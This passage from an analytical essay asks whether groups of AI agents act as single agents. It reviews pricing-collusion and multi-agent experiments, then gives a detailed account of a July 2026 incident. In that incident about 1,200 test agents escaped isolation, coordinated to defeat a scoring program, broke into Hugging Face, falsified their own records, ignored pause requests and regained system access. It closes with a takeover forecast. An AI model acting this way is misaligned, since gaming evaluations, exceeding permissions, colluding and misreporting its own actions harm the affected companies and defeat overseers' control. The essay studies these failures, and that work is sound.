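If a monopolist owned two furniture shops and one could supply chairs at half the other's cost, it would also shift sales towards that shop. When Calvano and colleagues gave one seller half the costs of the other, the index was still 0.76, but the less efficient seller gained proportionately more from the high prices. Together, the two sellers earned less than a single owner would have.

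Treating the pair as one firm therefore predicts high prices better than it predicts how the sellers divide the market. A one-firm model that gets this division wrong would fail Jørgensen and colleagues' exact test for a valid abstraction. The pair looks more like two parties keeping an agreement, although they never made one.

Still, such pairs can be quite coherent, because each program gives up an immediate gain, which keeps their joint profit high. They are also somewhat flexible. In 92% of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the two programs would return to their usual prices from any of the 225 possible situations. But they could only change prices, so if a law capped the price of chairs, they would have no other way to protect their profits.

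The programs appear to share a goal that is broader than either one's own task only in that it includes the other shop's profit. The goal doesn't extend beyond one market, or very far into the future. Each round is worth 95% of the one before, so a dollar earned 100 rounds later counts for less than a cent. A monopolist with a broader goal might buy up timber to keep a third shop from opening, or lobby for a law against new shops. The pricing programs could do neither, so we can't tell from their high prices whether they would have tried.

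## Do groups of language-model agents act as a unit in experiments?

Most tasks have no benchmark like the single owner in the pricing studies, so researchers who study groups of language-model agents have looked for substitutes. They can test whether the group as a whole carries information that its members lack separately, or they can give the same job to a group and to a single agent running on the same model and compare the results.

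### Information in the whole but not in the parts

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many players there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

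Agents that all respond the same way rarely win this game. Suppose ten agents have a target of 173. If they all guess 17, the total is 170, which is too low. If they all then guess 18, the total is 180, which is too high, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. To win, they have to make different guesses, such as seven guessing 17 and three guessing 18.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. The rules-only groups received the rules and some advice to search by halving the range. In the persona groups, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The remaining groups received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

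Riedl measured information in bits to find out whether a group was more than a collection of separate guessers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose two of the retailer's agents each promote either chairs or tables every day. Each agent's choice looks like a coin toss, but the two choices either match every day or differ every day.

| Pricing agent today | Advertising agent today | Tomorrow's choices |
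|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Chairs | Match |
| Chairs | Tables | Differ |
| Tables | Chairs | Differ |
| Tables | Tables | Match |

If we know only the pricing agent's choice or only the advertising agent's, the odds that tomorrow's choices will match are still even, but if we know both, we can predict with certainty whether they will match. The pair carries one bit of information that neither choice carries alone. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", because the choices differ when exactly one of the agents promotes tables.

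Now suppose the two agents always promote the same product and never change it. Either agent's choice reveals everything about tomorrow, so the second one is redundant. Information decomposition separates these cases by dividing what two agents tell us about the future into four parts:

Total information = from the first agent only + from the second agent only + from either one (redundancy) + from the combination only (synergy)

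Riedl calculated the synergy for every pair of agents in a group, using their current guesses to predict their next ones. A cruder score covers the whole group:

Group score = what the group's state reveals about its next state − the sum of what each member's state reveals about the group's next state

For the agents in the table, the group's state is whether their choices match, and the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. For the agents that always promote the same product, the group's state is the product, and the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A positive score is a sign of synergy, but a group can score below zero because its members all act alike. In the guessing game, the group's state was its error, the total minus the target. Small samples inflate measures like these, so Riedl also calculated them on versions of the data shuffled to remove any real links between agents or between rounds.

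Only about 3.5% of groups had a statistically significant group score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. When Riedl pooled the groups, however, the scores were above zero in all three conditions. Synergy between pairs of agents was easier to find in individual groups.

| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
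| Do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Stable differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated unit. The groups whose members thought about each other had the clearest roles, and only their members' guesses reliably predicted where the group was heading. Even in these groups, a third agent's guesses added almost no information beyond what the best pair already provided. The agents seem to have adjusted to the shared feedback without developing a complex division of labour.

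The results also depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and corrected for simple time trends, all the groups except those that thought about others showed significant synergy between pairs. When Riedl compared the groups with simulated agents that mechanically followed the feedback, only the groups that thought about others showed it. Riedl attributes the discrepancy to sparse data.

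Integration also did not clearly help the GPT-4.1 groups win, since success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better. Some of the coordination came from agents following the prompt, which told them to complement the group. Agents running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes spent so long on this instruction that they never finished. For example, an agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions without accounting for the change in the other agents' guesses.

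Synergy doesn't imply a goal. The two agents in the table have one full bit of synergy, but they aren't trying to achieve anything by matching or differing. Riedl measures how the parts fit together, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues use a causal test of whether one goal-seeking agent could replace those parts.

### Conventions that arise from pairs

Groups can also become more unified by settling on a shared way of doing things. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings. The prompt described a game with one partner and did not mention a larger population.

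Groups of 24 language-model agents choosing among ten letters agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, the groups reached agreement within about 15 rounds. Agents also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters. Nobody rewarded the agents for agreeing as a group, and no agent saw how popular each letter was.

The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. In one version of the game, the only letters were Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with chance, yet all 40 groups of them settled on M. The bias came from how the agents reacted to experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this one made M slightly more common, so agents met it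 more often, which made it more common still.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn the conventions by adding committed agents to groups that had already agreed on one letter. The committed agents always played the other letter.

| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
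| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The "minority" needed for a change ranged from a single agent to two-thirds of the group. The bias also varied by model. For Claude, the 26-to-14 split across 40 groups is weak evidence of any bias, since fair coin tosses would be at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

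Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may just be reproducing their training data, which probably includes research on games like this. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models, most correctly identified it as a coordination game in which the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice.

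In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models they questioned all took the game to be between two players. Two players who find a match should stick to it, but if every pair in a large group did that, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. Knowing the textbook answer also would not lead an agent to prefer M, or to abandon a successful letter because a few committed partners kept playing another. The reply is more convincing about the preference for M and the committed minorities than about convergence, because a general habit of copying successful choices could produce convergence.

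For the retailer, the collective bias means that testing one agent at a time could miss a preference that appears only when many agents interact. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q drifted back to M without any committed agents, so "the group prefers M" would have been a good prediction. This is still much less than a group goal, because the preference was for a letter in a game and the groups had no other way to protect it when enough agents played Q.

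### Copies that crowd into the same choice

Agents can behave very similarly and still be bad at working together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services that could together complete eight requests. The groups left some of that capacity unused. Researchers then gave each agent a number to take into account. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others they received different ones. The different numbers led to better use of the services, even though agents based on two of the models chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases. The numbers changed whether members of a group made the same choice at the same time.

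*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar problem in traffic. After a shared warning, agents running on the same model kept avoiding a road that had become the better choice. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. The researchers attribute this to identical models reacting to the same information.

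A common plan would have required some of the nine agents to make a different move, as with the trillionaire's prize that Hofstadter imagined, though an observer could mistake their identical moves for such a plan.

### When nobody in the team is responsible

A clearer test of unity compares a team with a single agent that is given the whole job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a project manager divided a programming task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. All nine agents ran on the same model and knew the project's goals, but the coders could not message one another.

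One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first target. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both targets.

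Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and no more than about 5 for the two other models. On a second task, recommending 50 news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Results from either task alone would therefore be misleading about how the gap changes as models improve.

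The transcripts suggest that the sepsis programs written by teams differed from those written by single agents because of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to deal with a problem when others are around who could do it. The finished programs alone could instead suggest that teams cared more about money. Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams than with single agents. Agents that did notice harm sometimes left it alone because it lay outside their own part of the program.

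Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. When the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. On the news task, the same adjustment only reduced the difference from 12 points to 10. The researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them at random, so even the sepsis result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

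The experiments on remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what changed. The table shows each change's improvement over the ordinary team in percentage points, averaged across the models.

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | +13 | +4 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | +26 | +2 |
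| A safety document written by the manager | +15 | +5 |
| Both the responsible coder and the document | +32 | +9 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24 | +12 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy, although it did not fully close the gap on the news task. The document didn't make agents more likely to test the sepsis program or notice its failures, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it simply made them more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder on the sepsis task to take responsibility for the whole program did not reliably help either.

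Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than single agents did. The gap was smaller for most of the other models. Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than single agents did.

The teams were coherent enough to produce working programs, but they were poor at pursuing a goal that belonged to no particular part of the work. As with the retailer's agents, dividing the work left out a consideration that would have restrained a single agent, even though every agent here knew about the safety goal. The most effective remedy was to assign that goal to one agent and let it change any agent's code. This makes the team more like a single agent because one member now acts somewhat like an orchestrator.

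### One agent for each user

The coders in those teams had the same client, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people who need the same limited resource. It compared a single coordinator agent that receives everyone's requests with teams in which each person has their own agent. The agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams.

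The experiments use four settings. In the first, researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. In the second, programmers need their code approved before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients. In the fourth, a group of people order a meal or book a trip together. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with messages allowed.

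| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code deadline | Value of approved code, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In each shared order or booking, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

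The reasons for failure varied. In the token setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between about four and seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can get closer to the best joint result while some of its members treat the others badly.

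The group orders often failed because of timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet read it. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated unchanged.

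Teams sometimes did better with less communication. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could not exchange messages succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with about 70% for teams that could. The agents could still read a shared set of patient notes, which may have been enough, much as termites can build a mound without talking. Opus 5 teams also failed mostly for reasons other than missing information. In the scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact for 80% of the urgent patients whom the team failed.

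The clinic is also where the teams improved most. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to finish booking before ending a call. Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with the 84% that the coordinator had achieved without those instructions. For the code deadline, telling the agents which work mattered most had a similar effect, and adding a team leader made little further difference. Poor coordination in one set-up therefore doesn't show that the same agents can't act together.

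### How multi-agent systems fail

These experiments cover only a few kinds of task. A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues looked more broadly at failures in seven popular systems for running groups of agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers sorted more than 1,600 runs into 14 kinds of failure with three broad causes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures due to each cause in a set of more than 200 runs.

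| Cause | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | Vague tasks, unclear roles, missing limits | 42% |
| Agents out of step with one another | Broken communication, conflicting objectives, different pictures of the situation | 37% |
| Checking | Missing or inadequate checks on the results | 21% |

The largest share of failures began with the people who designed the system, before the agents exchanged any messages. The sepsis teams had a related weakness, since their manager assigned eight jobs but none was to check the work as a whole. When agents do fail to coordinate, the problem often starts when one hands work to another. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies the faults in these hand-offs as missing data, shifting references, corrupted signals and agents that cannot do the work they receive.

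The percentages are shares of all failures, not the rate at which groups fail. They also come from old models. Clearer roles and better checks would remove many of these failures even if the models didn't improve, so a group's coherence today may be a poor guide to its coherence after a redesign.

### Why these experiments say little about broader aims

Experiments like these are better at isolating what makes a group coherent than at showing how coherent groups usually are. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the model and the task the same and changed only how the agents were organised, so organisation must explain the differences in safety. But they chose programming tasks on which earlier work had already found that teams were less safe, and Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios so that users' requests would conflict.

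A broader aim is much harder to detect this way, because the experimenters supplied the aims. Riedl's prompt told each agent to help its group reach the target. Flint Ashery and colleagues awarded points for matching, and the coders received a specification. Observing a group pursue the aim in its instructions can show how well it pursues an aim, but not whether it would acquire another.

The experiments also ended too soon for a broader aim to make much difference. An agent that remembers five meetings and earns points for matching letters has nothing to gain from money or influence. The simulation in the token setting covered a single night and scored only the jobs finished by the end, so even a group that cared about next month's research would have had no later use for any budget it saved.

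Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) see a similar gap in the research. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, they propose four conditions for a real society of AI agents: members with their own objectives, shared rules, freedom to decide how to act, and a large population that keeps interacting over time. They argue that no existing system fully meets all four. A software team with a planner, a coder and a reviewer does not meet the first, because its members exist only to serve the project. Lee and colleagues treat such a team as a single unit of action. The sepsis experiments suggest that even this kind of team may not act as one agent would.

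Larger and longer experiments would help only if they also gave groups a goal beyond the assigned task and an obstacle to get around. The July 2026 incident had more of both. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI's agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board.

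## What happened when about 1,200 AI agents organised themselves in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, broke into systems at both companies and sometimes falsified parts of their own records.

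Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents reasoned and worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

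### A request for help

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible by mistake, because the flaw the agent has to use can't lead to the flag. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its own task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. It left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scoring program would read the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. The agents spent the following days trying to defeat the check they expected, and the attack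 on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. OpenAI reports that none of it improved their scores.

### How many agents took part

Accounts of the incident give very different numbers because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched on the test |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board by 13 July |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face |
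| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files on the board |
| About 1.2 million | Raw entries on the board, mostly fragments of those files |

Over 90% of the 533 agents joined the attack, so roughly 200 of the 700 attackers must have been newer to the board. But even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, just 6% used the board.

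The agents that took part were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's technical report says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

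### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They focused on 7 to 13 July, using the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to identify which agent had written each one. They traced 93 to an exact action and another six to a particular agent, which suggests that few important agents were missing from the transcripts.

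OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained actions the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but more thorough falsification would have been harder to detect.

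A larger problem is that nobody could read so much material in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that this may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The message counts are therefore stronger evidence than the judgements about motives, and the most striking quotations may not be typical.

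### Names, mailboxes and rules

Nobody gave the agents rules for using the board, so they developed their own. They chose names, often based on their task numbers, and addressed messages to one another. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent found that the main list had grown too long and apparently came up with the same idea independently. Its mailbox had 12 entries by 11 July. The first agent known to have copied the idea created a mailbox that eventually held 124 entries.

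The agents coordinated shared work using a few words, such as HOLD, STOP, VETO and "owner". In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it. The file disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case. It then announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

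In other cases, the rules worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless someone objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had "ignored our pause requests" while their messages blocked its own.

Any agent could post under any name, which also caused trouble. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys. Wijk and colleagues found 19 agents that used keys that day and 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

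### A founder and its successor

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget for reasoning. The founder handed it a file of findings and unfinished projects, although OpenAI had not meant the two agents to communicate.

The successor decided it "should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". It divided the work into three main approaches: changing the programs that agents had to attack, changing the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. The agents it assigned to these approaches often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

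The successor had a lot of influence for one agent, but far less than control. It made about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* puts its total at 196, or about 10% of all assignments, which implies that agents made roughly 2,000 in all. The successor also didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. The founder had first suggested looking for useful data there, another agent found a way in, and others then coordinated the attack.

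### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some experiments could give information about the scoring only after the agent running them had submitted its answer and stopped. Others risked breaking the agent's own task. An agent that ran either kind could expect little or no benefit, but other agents could use the result. The successor assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers for these experiments, mostly agents that had nearly used up their budgets.

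One recruit, KAM1196A, promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it that the result could save hundreds of others and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A's reasoning ended with "We'll honor", although Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it went through with the test. An agent with a very large remaining budget also hesitated, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment backed out of its own, removing its code minutes before submitting because it estimated that the risk to its task was greater than the benefit.

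The agents may have given up very little by making these decisions, even though the decisions look like devotion to the group. Many volunteers believed they would fail anyway, because their records showed they had already seen the flag. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that running a test would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it gave up its own chance to run the test, it would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3. The agent would run the test even if it valued another agent's pass only 1/150 as much as its own. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would have to value the others' passes at least 1/6 as much as its own. Sacrifices by agents with good prospects would therefore be much stronger evidence that they cared about the group.

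Some other evidence suggests concern for peers. Agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any trying to free-ride on others' work.

### Agents that refused

A few agents read the board and left. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when a third agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a person. OpenAI also describes agents that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

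Most agents that had doubts carried on. One acknowledged that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but continued after another agent wrote GO on the board with a six-minute deadline. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought reporting the problem was not their task, much as Srinivasan and colleagues' coders left alone harm outside their own part of the program.

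The group could therefore show some restraint, but this depended on which agent happened to read a message. One agent objected to the email proposal, but hundreds joined the much more serious plan to break into another company.

### A partly unified group whose work outlasted its members

The group could do things its members could not do alone. For example, a single agent can't learn what happens after its own run ends, but an agent on the board could leave a test for others to read. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones. They also say they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody has compared the group with one agent that had the same total budget, as Srinivasan and colleagues did for programming teams.

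The agents acted only partly like a single agent. Hundreds of them worked on related projects and often respected one another's claims, but they also duplicated work, overwrote files and followed several coordinators. Some ignored other agents' requests to pause, which a single agent controlling them all would have had no reason to do.

The group was more impressive at changing course. At first, only about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. After one of them showed that it could read files there, the share rose to over 90% within hours. The agents read about the discovery, and many stopped what they were doing without a coordinator ordering it.

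The work also continued after its leaders stopped. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators don't know. By early that morning, all eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but on 13 July the remaining agents were still pursuing earlier projects, and a different agent was coordinating some of them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different model found material the earlier agents had left and used it on 19 July to regain access to OpenAI's systems.

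An earlier event shows that the group didn't always need its records. Agents had been leaving one another messages in the software store since May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store after heavy use crashed it, which erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day, even though the new agents could not have read the old messages. OpenAI thinks the agents' model had learned to look for unofficial channels during training, partly because it had practised working with other agents when that was allowed. This supports Ngo's view that groups are more likely to act like a single agent if developers train their members to cooperate. It also means that some of the group's flexibility came from the base model.

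### Did the agents want more than to pass the test?

If the agents' only aim was to pass the test, they used very broad means for a narrow goal. To look for other aims, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
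| To learn about or reach the scoring program | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain login details or shared computing resources | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

For about 60 agents, the main reason for the attack was the scoring program, and for about 30 it was solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions more, but both accounts connect the attack to passing the test.

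The 66 agents that wanted access or resources are harder to interpret. Access and resources are typical instrumental goals, so wanting them doesn't reveal what an agent ultimately wanted. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began looking for whatever might be useful to the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is the best evidence for a new aim, but it is ambiguous, because the agents may still have been working towards their original goals. An employee who spends all day repairing a company's computers can likewise be working towards its profits without thinking about them.

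The agents' aim became broader than their original instructions in two ways. Each agent started out trying to pass its own task, but the aim became finding a trick that would let all of them pass, which covered hundreds of tasks. Some agents also acted for results that would arrive only after they had stopped running. But nothing in the investigators' account shows the group pursuing a goal that would still matter after the test ended.

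The successor's behaviour also fits the narrower aim. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs that agents had to attack. When the agents it had assigned to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, whereas an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had reason to stay. But the successor's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

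A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could rerun the test in a secure copy of the system and, once the agents were well organised, tell them that the scoring program would accept any correct flag. Agents that only wanted to pass would submit their flags and stop. If they kept gathering access, wanting to pass would no longer explain their behaviour. The closest events to this may be those of 13 to 19 July, when agents gained extensive control of some of OpenAI's own systems. But Wijk and colleagues had no remit to study those events, and OpenAI's report describes what the agents did in much more detail than why they did it.

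### An authority, a hive mind or many copies

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents created something that then governed them. Grinbaum calls it "the Board", which is distinct from the message board the agents used. Each agent helped establish conventions, which later agents encountered as rules already in force. KAM1196A gave "We should obey collective" as a reason for risking its own run. The Board lasted while its members changed, and it contained roles such as owner, recruiter and coordinator. Grinbaum describes it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The Board had no stable membership and no single procedure for reaching decisions, so it would not meet conditions like List and Pettit's for a group agent.

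Grinbaum is right that messages from peers changed what agents did, as the email veto shows, but it is less clear that the messages' authority came from the group. Language models learn to follow instructions, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. An agent that obeys any firmly worded message would also have obeyed GO. To test whether the group's authority mattered, researchers could compare how agents respond to the same order from a respected coordinator and from a stranger.

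Many news reports went further than Grinbaum. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* said the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own". Grinbaum cites other outlets that wrote of a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". "Hive mind" is a poor description of agents that argued, ignored one another and sometimes refused to take part. Grinbaum also warns that blaming the group may reduce scrutiny of the people who designed and supervised the agents.

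The title of Grinbaum's paper refers to an ancient Jewish text in which fallen angels become a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The AI agents had no such founding moment. They never agreed to form a group, and when PHASEONE10841 asked for help, another board had already been in use for about five hours.

A more modest explanation, which accounts for much of what happened, is that hundreds of copies of one model faced similar tasks, shared a false belief about the scoring and could read the same record. Copies would tend to be drawn to the same discoveries, which helps to explain why so many turned to Hugging Face so quickly. Their similarity would also explain why agents understood very terse messages from unfamiliar agents, and why two of them invented the same kind of mailbox. Agents that reasoned like Kundu and colleagues' models might also have expected the others to share information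 if they shared it themselves.

This leaves out the division of labour, which copies can't achieve just by reacting alike. The successor could post a message assigning one agent to study the scoring and another to recruit volunteers. The copies were willing to cooperate because they shared dispositions, and they managed to do different things by using the names, assignments and claims of ownership on the board. Neither explanation requires the group to have had a goal that its members lacked.

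In a personal assessment at the end of August, Cotra was more concerned about where this could lead. Cotra felt the incident was more than halfway from the kinds of cheating publicly known six months earlier to AI agents taking control from humans. Cotra expected leading models would probably be able, within another six months, to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Those copies could then draw in more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

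No agreed scale exists for judging whether an incident is halfway to a takeover, and the forecast period runs until the end of February 2027. OpenAI instead calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and influence from peers all at once. In tests after the incident, its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its public products. That suggests conditions in the test mattered a great deal, although it doesn't show what a group would do if it had already begun to cooperate under those safeguards.

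Cotra's scenario also requires agents to behave differently from those in July, which tried hard to fool a scoring program but made little effort to hide from people. But agents might not need a broad goal to start hiding. If they expected many more tests, lasting secret access to the company's computers would help them pass every one.

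## Can large-scale harm arise when nothing has a broad goal?

The July agents shared at least one aim, which was to pass a test. Large effects can also come from agents with no shared aim or plan. In his 2020 analysis of agency, Ngo pointed out that humanity took over the world this way, without anyone having to plan across centuries. Over thousands of years, many people each tried to extend their own influence a little, perhaps by improving a tool or exploring just beyond familiar ground.

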